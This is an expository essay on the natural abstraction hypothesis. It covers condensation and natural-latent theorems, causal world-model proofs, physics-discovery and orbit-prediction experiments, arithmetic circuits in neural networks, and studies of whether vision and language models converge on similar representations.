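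A better system has one notebook for the shape that all the clusters share, one for each pair's position, one for each cluster's centre, and one for each point's small displacement from its cluster's centre. To look up a single point, the clerk fetches one notebook of each kind. For a question about two points in the same cluster, the clerk needs only one more, for the second point's displacement. These notebooks correspond to what a person would probably notice on the sheet.

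Eisenstat compares the amount of text the clerk fetches with the minimum needed to answer the questions, which is the combined uncertainty in the answers. In the mathematical version, latent variables replace the notebooks, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. The clustering example falls slightly short because one point doesn't reveal exactly where its cluster's centre is, so the clerk fetches slightly more information than the question needs.

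According to Eisenstat's agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same data determine each other, concept by concept. A concept here includes the more general variables that help interpret it. For example, to match one agent's variable for a cluster's centre, another agent may need its own variables for the centre, the pair and the shared shape. The match is looser for imperfect condensations, because one agent may spread the same information across several neighbouring concepts. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) calls this general result the objectivity theorem.

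Natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent over some observations always yields a condensation with about twice the error, in which the latent is the only variable the observations share. Conversely, a good condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations. We can recover this weaker latent from the group when any one observation is missing, but not necessarily from a single observation.

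*Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises the theory as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains. That holds only for data that condense well, and some data do not. For example, perfect condensation is impossible when X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match. No two of these variables share information, so perfect condensation would rule out shared notebooks and require one bit for each variable, three in all. But any two of the variables determine the third, so two bits should be enough to record all three.

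Demski also notes that condensation counts how much information must be retrieved but ignores how much computation is needed to use it. A clerk who fetches a very short notebook would therefore count as efficient even if working out the answer took a thousand years. Minsky's argument for shared concepts and the argument made by the critic's opponent in the 2020 discussion both relied on limited computing power, which this theory leaves out.

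### Dividing the world into parts

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had already criticized Wentworth's earlier theorems in their 2023 review *Natural Abstractions*. They objected that the theorems mostly concerned infinite limits, whereas real systems are finite, and that the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. The theorems also described what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would encode it. Important claims, such as that the abstractions would have few dimensions, had little theoretical support. The reviewers also worried that, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, no major experiment had tested the hypothesis.

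Wentworth accepted most of this. He said he had been overexcited when he made one of the claims, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. He defended his informal proofs by arguing that exact definitions are a waste of effort until one knows which definitions are right. Similarly, he argued that researchers who run experiments while unsure of the details can easily measure the wrong thing, though he had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits.

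He disagreed about the choice of variables. Because physical influences are local, he saw strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches, and he thought no sensible mind would use variables that mix distant patches. One reviewer replied that physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from all of them.

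For example, suppose two thermometers measure the temperature of a room, with small independent errors of the same typical size. The temperature is close to a natural latent over the two readings. But if we describe the readings by their average and their difference, only the average contains information about the temperature. The temperature is then no longer redundant, although we have lost no information.

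The 2025 theorems answer the objection about infinite limits, because they apply to two finite observations and put exact bounds on the errors. They still depend on the choice of variables, since Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to break their observations into parts. That assumption is reasonable for people and cameras, which both divide the world by place and time, but less certain for a system that receives its data in a very different form.

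### When one agent predicts better

A superintelligence would predict many things better than people can, so the two would not agree on all observables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for this, since it requires the agents to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For example, a person and a superintelligence could make the same predictions about the temperature in two corners of a room, while the superintelligence made far better predictions about how smoke would swirl between those corners. The theorem would then apply to the temperatures but not to the smoke.

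A reader of the web version of *Natural Latents* suggested more generally that in any area where a superintelligence does not predict much better than people, its variables should contain approximate versions of the variables people use. The reply was that this is correct if the theorems tolerate approximate agreement, but the tiny-mixtures example shows that they don't always.

However, the proof requires only partial agreement between Alice and Bob. It assumes only that, in Bob's model, his latent variable mediates between the two observations and both observations give the same value for Alice's concept. He can be much better than Alice at predicting everything else. If a superintelligence expected two parts of a gas to have the same temperature, and its variables explained the connection between the parts, those variables would reveal the temperature, whatever else they contained. The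 argument fails for a concept that depends on a human mistake, because a better predictor would expect the two observations to disagree in cases where people expect them to match.

It also matters which concept is redundant. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same object from two sides. Each shows whether the object looks like a tree, so the theorem applies to "looks like a tree". For the steel phone mast, both photographs wrongly suggest a living plant. An AI's variables could therefore include "looks like a tree" but not "is a living plant", even if people care only about the latter. Another reader of *Natural Latents* raised the general problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

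Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee that anyone could find a translation. Bob's latent variable could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which would still determine the colour of the pack but be unreadable without the key. Researchers would also have to discover which observations a concept concerns. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect a network's internal model with a person's, and takes current methods for reading networks as a sign that their concepts are not entirely alien. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, though, a reply about the project's plans warned that anyone applying the theorems directly to language models was "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions.

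The theorem does imply that if a trained network predicts X₂ from X₁ as well as possible, every layer the information passes through must mediate between them and so contain the natural latent in some form. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited room for information to represent natural latents, because no smaller variable would mediate between X₁ and X₂. They expect the same of systems that must withstand faults in individual inputs, because the information in a natural latent is available from several places. They offer both as intuitions, not theorems. A network with plenty of room could carry X₁ forward almost unchanged, just as Bob could remember the whole first card, and so always be able to name the pack's colour, but never use the colour in a decision.

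## Whether a capable agent must have these abstractions at all

The theorems about natural latents concern agents whose variables explain how their observations are related, but an agent might act well without such variables. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting needs no internal model. A thermostat works this way. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and has no variable for the weather, the windows or the people in the room.

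Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is too weak to rule this out, despite the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They proved that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a fixed response to each state of the system. The response could be the same in every state, so a heater that runs all year could count as a model of the house. Two later theorems from Google DeepMind apply only to agents that meet stricter requirements, but they establish more about those agents.

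### Adapting to changed surroundings

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned an approximate causal model of them. A causal model represents which variables affect which others, and how likely each variable's values are given its causes. It can therefore predict the results of interventions as well as correlations. For example, a causal model of the weather would predict that rain often follows a falling barometer, but that pushing the needle down would not bring rain.

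The theorem has four main assumptions:

- the variables that describe the surroundings include every common cause of any two of them;
- the agent's decision does not alter those variables, just as a forecast does not alter the weather;
- no single way of deciding is best in all surroundings;
- the agent knows what has changed, and still does nearly as well as possible after any change to individual variables and any random mixture of such changes.

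The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Taking it scores 3 points more than leaving it at home if it rains, and 1 point less if it stays dry. The agent should therefore take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in four. An observer who knows these scores wants to find p, the chance of rain when something forces the wind to blow from the west.

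The observer sets up a lottery in which the wind is from the west with probability q, and otherwise the day is certain to be dry. If p is the chance of rain in a west wind, the overall chance of rain is q × p, so the agent's choice flips when q × p = 0.25. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.625, p must be 0.4. A similar lottery for an east wind, with certain rain as the alternative, might give 0.1, and the difference shows that wind direction affects rain. By repeating this for every variable that affects the agent's points, the observer can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

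The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides as well as possible. If it falls slightly short, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely results vary but not their average, require a coincidence that almost no environment contains. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

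Few real agents could meet the fourth assumption. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that is new to her. To judge their risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. But she needs only part of the full model, because she does not have to cope with every possible change to every variable. The second assumption may matter less. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that claims the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for agents whose decisions affect the world they are trying to do well in.

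### Pursuing long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives new goals while the rules of its world stay the same. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

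In this setting a world model is a list of probabilities, one for each result of each action in each state. The theorem states that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can recover each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, then for an event with a probability of 0.5, its model's estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1. If the agent does equally well on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. An agent can therefore fail quite often and still contain an accurate model, if it can pursue long goals.

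This proof also relies on a switch. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The second goal is more likely to be achieved until r reaches 70, when the first becomes more likely. An observer who tries every value of r and sees the robot switch at 70 can conclude that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in this estimate.

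Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The theorem also shows that an agent that only pursues results one step ahead needs no model of this kind, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is. Brooks's view therefore still holds for machines like the thermostat. An agent with longer goals can still misjudge how likely rare events are. If it pursues goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the theorem permits an error of about 0.006 for an event with a probability of 0.001, six times the probability itself.

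A capable agent may not need to know all the causes. If two things change together, such as a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with them. It needs to know once someone might interfere, for example by holding a match to the thermometer, which would raise the reading without noticeably warming the room. The case that every capable mind has a concept of cause is therefore strongest for minds that have to cope with such interference.

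### The variables are given in advance

Both proofs assume that someone has already chosen the variables. The observer with the umbrella asked about wind and rain because people already divide the weather that way.

Two equally capable agents can describe the same environment with different variables. For example, a room with a lamp that is on or off and a door that is open or closed has four possible states. One agent describes the room with the variables "lamp on" and "door open". Another uses "lamp on" and "matching", which is true if the lamp is on and the door open, or if the lamp is off and the door closed. The values of either pair identify exactly one of the four states. Both agents can hold the same transition probabilities and pursue the same goals equally well, so the 2025 theorem applies to both and doesn't show which pair of variables an agent uses.

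"Matching" is a clumsy concept, like Goodman's "grue". Flipping the light switch changes one variable in the first description and two in the second, so an agent with little memory has good reason to prefer the first. That reason depends on how much thinking each description requires, which is not a factor in either theorem.

The theorems do support translation. If people state goals or changes in their own variables and an agent copes with all of them, some procedure can compute a model in those variables from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not show the agent plans with such a model. The guarantee also covers only the variables in which the agent has proved competent, so a system that copes with every change in wind and rain need not have a concept of betrayal.

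The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, so no variables are latent. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case. More theorems would still leave unexplained why an agent uses some concepts rather than others. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

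### Variables from video

In physics, the number of variables is less open to choice than the variables themselves. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that tries to find both from video, without any knowledge of physics. One frame of their pendulum video contains 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours). Yet two numbers describe the pendulum completely: the angle of its arm and how fast that angle is changing. A single frame shows only the angle, because a still picture doesn't show speed.

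The program works in two stages. In the first, a network compresses two consecutive frames into a much shorter list of numbers and predicts the next two frames from that list. The program then treats each list as a point in space and estimates how many dimensions the points occupy by measuring how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2 if the points lie on a line, by 4 if they lie on a surface, and by 16 if they fill a four-dimensional space. In the second stage, another network compresses each list to one variable per dimension. Both stages are necessary, because the predictions broke down when Chen and colleagues made the first network's list that short from the start.

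They tested the program on nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. They report that it accurately estimated the number of variables for the systems where physicists already know that number. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, needs four variables, usually two angles and two speeds of rotation.

Any complete, non-redundant description of a rigid double pendulum's state needs four variables, whoever writes it. This is good evidence that the world fixes something about a mind's model, but it doesn't fix which four variables the model uses. Even a single pendulum can be described in different ways. One could use the arm's angle and speed, or its angle now and its angle a twentieth of a second ago, from which anyone can work out the speed. Chen and colleagues give kinetic and potential energy as another possible pair, but the energies do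 not show which side the arm is on or which way it is moving.

Translation is easy in these cases. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that its program, given film of systems including a real double pendulum, found dynamics that agree closely with classical mechanics. It also reports that three variables, instead of the velocity at every point, could describe the state of a fluid flowing past a cylinder.

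### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict a physical system very well without showing any sign of the physicists' central concept. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. Kepler's rules are enough to predict the planets' positions without using the concept of force. For example, the square of a planet's orbital period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the sun in multiples of Earth's distance, so a planet four times as far out as Earth takes eight years to complete an orbit.

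In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

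Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's concepts by studying how the network learned a new task, rather than by examining its internal activity. A network that already organises orbits around forces should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They gave this network the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different laws, none of them like Newton's. One was

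F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and two others also left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The comparison was somewhat unequal because the comparison model received the masses, which a network that sees only positions has little chance of working out. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on its mass, just as heavy and light balls fall together. The lack of masses doesn't easily explain the laws that omit distance, because anyone can calculate a planet's distance from its position and the sun's.

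In the same study, Vafa and colleagues found a clearer sign of what such networks learn instead. They trained several network designs on records of Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and then had the networks reconstruct the board from the moves. The networks often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one. The networks seemed to group together boards that allowed the same next moves, which is a good abstraction for a system whose only task is to predict the next move.

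Richens and Everitt describe earlier, more favourable results from an Othello network. Researchers could read the board from the network's internal activity, and altering that activity changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. Both sets of results can be right, because a network may contain information about the full board yet rely on a coarser grouping when it learns a new task.

This doesn't contradict the theorems. The orbit network never had to move a planet or cope with a change in the law of gravity, so its task didn't require a concept of force. But its failure counts against the idea that accurate prediction alone will lead a network to the concepts scientists use. The design of the network also matters. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler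 to Newton* (2026) uses the same test to investigate why the transformer failed.

### One theory for several systems

Vafa and colleagues' network could apply a different law to each sample because nothing required it to find one law for all of them. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built that requirement into their networks. Each network was trained on several physical systems, such as a weight on a spring, a pendulum and a planet. It could learn a separate energy-like function for each system, but had to use one shared rule to turn those functions into predictions of motion. The rule could combine 172 mathematical terms in any proportions.

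Physicists have two standard theories that fit this pattern. Both start from kinetic energy, which depends on speed, and potential energy, which depends on position. The Hamiltonian theory uses their sum, and the Lagrangian theory uses their difference, kinetic minus potential. For a weight on a spring, in units where its total energy is 0.5, the sum stays at 0.5 throughout the motion. The difference is −0.5 at full stretch, where the weight is still and all its energy is potential, and rises to 0.5 at the middle, where all its energy is kinetic. Although the two functions behave differently, each predicts the same motion when used with its own theory's rule.

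Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks separately on each of four systems. The networks gave individual terms very different weights, but the main pattern of activity was strongly correlated across most of them, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the same theory. Of the networks trained on only the spring or the spring and pendulum, more than 90 per cent learned a function closer to the Hamiltonian than to the Lagrangian. Most switched to the Lagrangian as harder systems followed. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian theory accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the quantities compared, against 73 per cent for the Hamiltonian.

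The networks also needed fewer terms as they learned more systems. One network used 20 terms to predict the spring at first, but only 6 after it had learned to handle four systems at once. This supports Shah's forecast that training on a wider range of situations pushes a system towards more general concepts.

The agreement is weaker evidence about very different minds. All the networks had the same design, the same list of possible terms, and the same variables (positions and velocities). Fu and colleagues suggest that the choice of variables helps explain the switch. The Lagrangian theory is expressed directly in positions and velocities, whereas the Hamiltonian needs a special form of momentum that can be hard to write down. Networks given momentum might have kept the Hamiltonian. The order of study also mattered, since networks that began with harder systems came to rely on different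 terms.

A mind that used the other theory would not be hard to understand. The sum and difference of two energies together determine both, and physicists routinely convert one theory into the other.

### Adding on a circle

Number is the best candidate for a universal abstraction, and Minsky expected every evolving intelligence to come across arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete method that small transformers use to add numbers that wrap around to 0 after 112. In this arithmetic, 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113, or 17.

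To add 50 and 80 modulo 113, a person would add the numbers and subtract 113, while the network converts them to angles. Dividing a full circle into 113 steps makes each step about 3.186 degrees, so 50 becomes 159.3 degrees and 80 becomes 254.9 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, or 17 steps.

The network does not store angles as such. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

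cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 50 and 80, the right-hand side is 0.244 + 0.341 = 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 18 scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles where each step is a larger turn. If a step is 20 times as large, 18 scores only 0.44. Other wrong answers score well on that circle but worse on the rest, so 17 has the highest total score.

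The network first memorises the sums it sees in training, which are only some of the 12,769 possible sums. At that stage it gets nearly all of these right but does badly on the rest. Much later, its performance on the unseen sums improves sharply, an effect researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing gradually before the improvement, and that the memorised answers then faded. A memorised table can substitute for an abstraction for a while, as it can for the agent that has no concept of a bird, but in this network training eventually replaced the table with the general method.

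Another network can use different steps. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods for the same task, called the clock and the pizza. The clock method is the one above. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 50 and 80, that point lies in the direction of 207.1 degrees, half of 414.2. For 60 and 70, which have the same sum, it lies in the same direction, so the direction indicates the sum. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can run several methods in parallel.

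How different these methods are depends on how closely we compare them. Both place numbers on circles, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies such networks. Even if it does, the algorithm would be universal only for modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around, and that cannot replace ordinary counting.

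### The same sum by different steps

Language models have to handle ordinary numbers, which have a size as well as a place in a cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Position along the helix gives a number's size, and position around it gives its place in cycles such as the one formed by the last digit. The models appear to add by a version of the clock method. For example, on a circle of ten, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

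Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. If the first pathway narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, as people usually write it, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation did not match the pathways the researchers had found.

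Other networks do arithmetic less tidily, or in a way closer to the method taught in school. Vafa and colleagues cite a study that found a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, in a language model doing arithmetic. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions transformers that add long numbers digit by digit, using different methods for different positions.

People and these systems each have some variable that stands for the sum of 36 and 59, but they reach the sum by different steps. The arguments of Minsky and Wentworth apply much more strongly to quantities than to the procedures for computing them. Facts about sheep and coins determine what 36 and 59 add up to, but the steps depend on what is easy for a particular brain or network to compute. Similarity scores that compare the activity of two networks could also be high because the networks represent the same quantities, even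 if their procedures differ.

A shared quantity is enough for many purposes. An engineer can read a system's total from the helix without knowing how the system computed it. But predicting where the system will go wrong requires knowing the procedure. Carrying digits works for numbers of any length, while combining a rough estimate with the last digit works only if the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers. The estimate must be accurate to within about 5 per cent for a sum near 100, and to within about five parts in a million for a sum near a million. A system using this method could therefore add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly and still fail on six-digit ones.

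## Whether separately trained networks and brains converge

Researchers had to examine the internals of a few networks to find the steps networks use to add 36 and 59. To compare hundreds of networks at once, researchers use similarity scores, which measure whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other.

### How to compare two representations

When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the layer's representation of the input. We can't match two networks' lists number by number, because the fortieth number in one has no counterpart in the other. Most similarity scores therefore compare how close together each network places the same pairs of inputs.

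Suppose that an image network and a text network each represent five things by a single number:

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Text network | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k closest neighbours of each item in both networks and takes the average share that match. With k = 2, the wolf's neighbours are the dog and the cat in both networks, and the cat's are the dog and the wolf in both. The dog's neighbours are the wolf and the cat in the image network, but the cat and the car in the text network, so only one of the two matches. The car and the lorry also have one match each, because the animal closest to them is the cat in one network and the dog in the other. The score is

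(2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (5 × 2) = 0.7

Randomly shuffling the items in one network would give an expected score of k/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.5 here. A score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 above chance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, not only the nearest ones. For each network, we make a table of how similarly it represents the two items in each pair. We then subtract the averages and calculate how well the two tables match. CKA is 1 if the networks arrange the items in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. In this example it is 0.88, mainly because both networks put the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. Researchers call CKA a global measure and nearest neighbours a local one.

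### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a network that learns enough from either will recover the structure of the world that cast them.

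Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. They sorted the networks by how many of 19 other visual tasks each could do well. The networks that could do most of the tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. But many of the networks had learned from artificial images, so the difference between realistic and artificial training data may explain part of this pattern.

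They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision networks received only the pictures, and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its groupings of neighbouring items matched those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear.

The highest score was about 0.16, which means that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours Huh and colleagues compared. That is about 16 times the level expected by chance, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the networks.

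Some of the gap must come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. The scores rose when Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions. The result also depended on the method. They averaged the activity over all the words in each caption, but found no strong agreement when they used only the activity at the last word. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even when they compared networks of the same type.

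They suggest three reasons why networks would converge:

- tasks: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options;
- capacity: if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it;
- simplicity: training favours simple solutions, and may do so more strongly in larger networks.

The task-based reason is close to Shah's argument that broader training leads to more general features, and the simplicity-based reason resembles Minsky's principle of sparseness. None of the three reasons requires the best representation to be a picture of reality, so Kulveit could accept them all.

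Huh and colleagues support the link with reality by an argument about an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. For the best such network, the similarity between a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For example, if helmets appear in 1 per cent of scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes with a bicycle, the ratio inside the brackets is 20. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, this ratio would be the same for pictures and words, so a vision network and a language model would learn the same similarities.

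Colour gives some evidence that representations learned from different kinds of real data can converge. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear near each other in photographs, then arranged the colours so that frequent neighbours were close together. The arrangement roughly matched the one in language models trained only on text, and both resembled how people perceive colour.

The argument fails where pictures and words carry different information. A caption cannot convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The concepts that matter most for human values are mostly hard to convey in a picture, so we would learn little about them from even strong agreement between vision and language models.

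### Correcting for chance

Huh and colleagues' paper started a dispute about measurement that was still going on in October 2026. In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of values in each layer's list. If two unrelated networks each spread their representations evenly over d directions, their expected CKA score on n inputs is d/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.05 for 50 directions and 0.49 for 500. The chance level for nearest neighbours depends only on k and n, so width hardly affects it.

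The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs. Even if all 768 scores were due to chance, the highest would be larger than a typical one, and deeper networks have more pairs to compare.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that most pictures had the wrong one, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took as a threshold the score that only 5 per cent of them exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

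calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

and set it to zero if the result was negative.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other global measures similarly lost their trend. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A further test showed that the networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

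Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than claiming that they converge on all distances, because networks that match on all distances must also match on neighbours, but the reverse is not true. Two minds that matched only on neighbours could agree that a terrier is like a spaniel and a bus is like a lorry, yet disagree about whether dogs are more like buses or mushrooms.

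Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that this pattern arises because a network represents a thing roughly as a sum of its attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "large". Different networks may represent a thing with largely the same attributes but give them different weights. Things that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every good network, but the distances between less similar things will depend on the weights. In support, they used a second network to split each representation into a small number of active features, which were often more alike across vision and language than the original representations.

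If this explanation is right, it fits the natural abstraction hypothesis fairly well, since the hypothesis doesn't require minds to give equal weight to the variables they share.

### Untrained networks

Shuffled captions show how similar two networks would look if their inputs were unrelated, but not how similar they would look if neither had learned anything. Usama and Chang made the second comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), testing 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

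Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The average CKA between two networks was 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks also had a larger share of common neighbours, 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less alike.

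This result seriously weakens the case for treating a high score between two language models as evidence that both have discovered something about the world. A likely explanation is that an untrained network still passes on some information about its input, so two problems with similar wording produce similar activity in any network of this design. Similarity in the input cannot easily explain the agreement between vision and language, since a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have almost nothing in common before a network has learned about both. The scores between vision and language models are much lower, but they are better evidence that the networks have learned something about the world.

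Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). These scores don't include Gröger and colleagues' correction, but the nearest-neighbour scores, which width affects less, showed the same difference. If similarity came from modelling reality well, we would expect the opposite. In mathematics the difference was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because few methods lead to a correct answer in mathematics, whereas in other subjects successful models can reason in different ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

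Agreement between the networks also fell sharply from earlier to later layers. Usama and Chang divided the layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models therefore seem to process a problem similarly at first and then work towards an answer differently. The same was true of arithmetic, where networks reach the same sum by different steps.

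### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could therefore explain why the trend was lost in CKA.

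To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, the image network's tree links wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to car and car to lorry. The text network's tree links wolf to cat, cat to dog, dog to car and car to lorry. The two trees share two of their four links, cat–dog and car–lorry, so the score is 0.5.

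Across the 204 pairs of networks, agreement on the tree survived the correction for chance and generally grew with the size of the networks, as agreement on neighbours did. You and colleagues then made both tests stricter by giving less credit for a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. For lengths d₁ and d₂, after putting both networks on a common scale, the credit was

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

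where a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Credit if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement remaining | Tree agreement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
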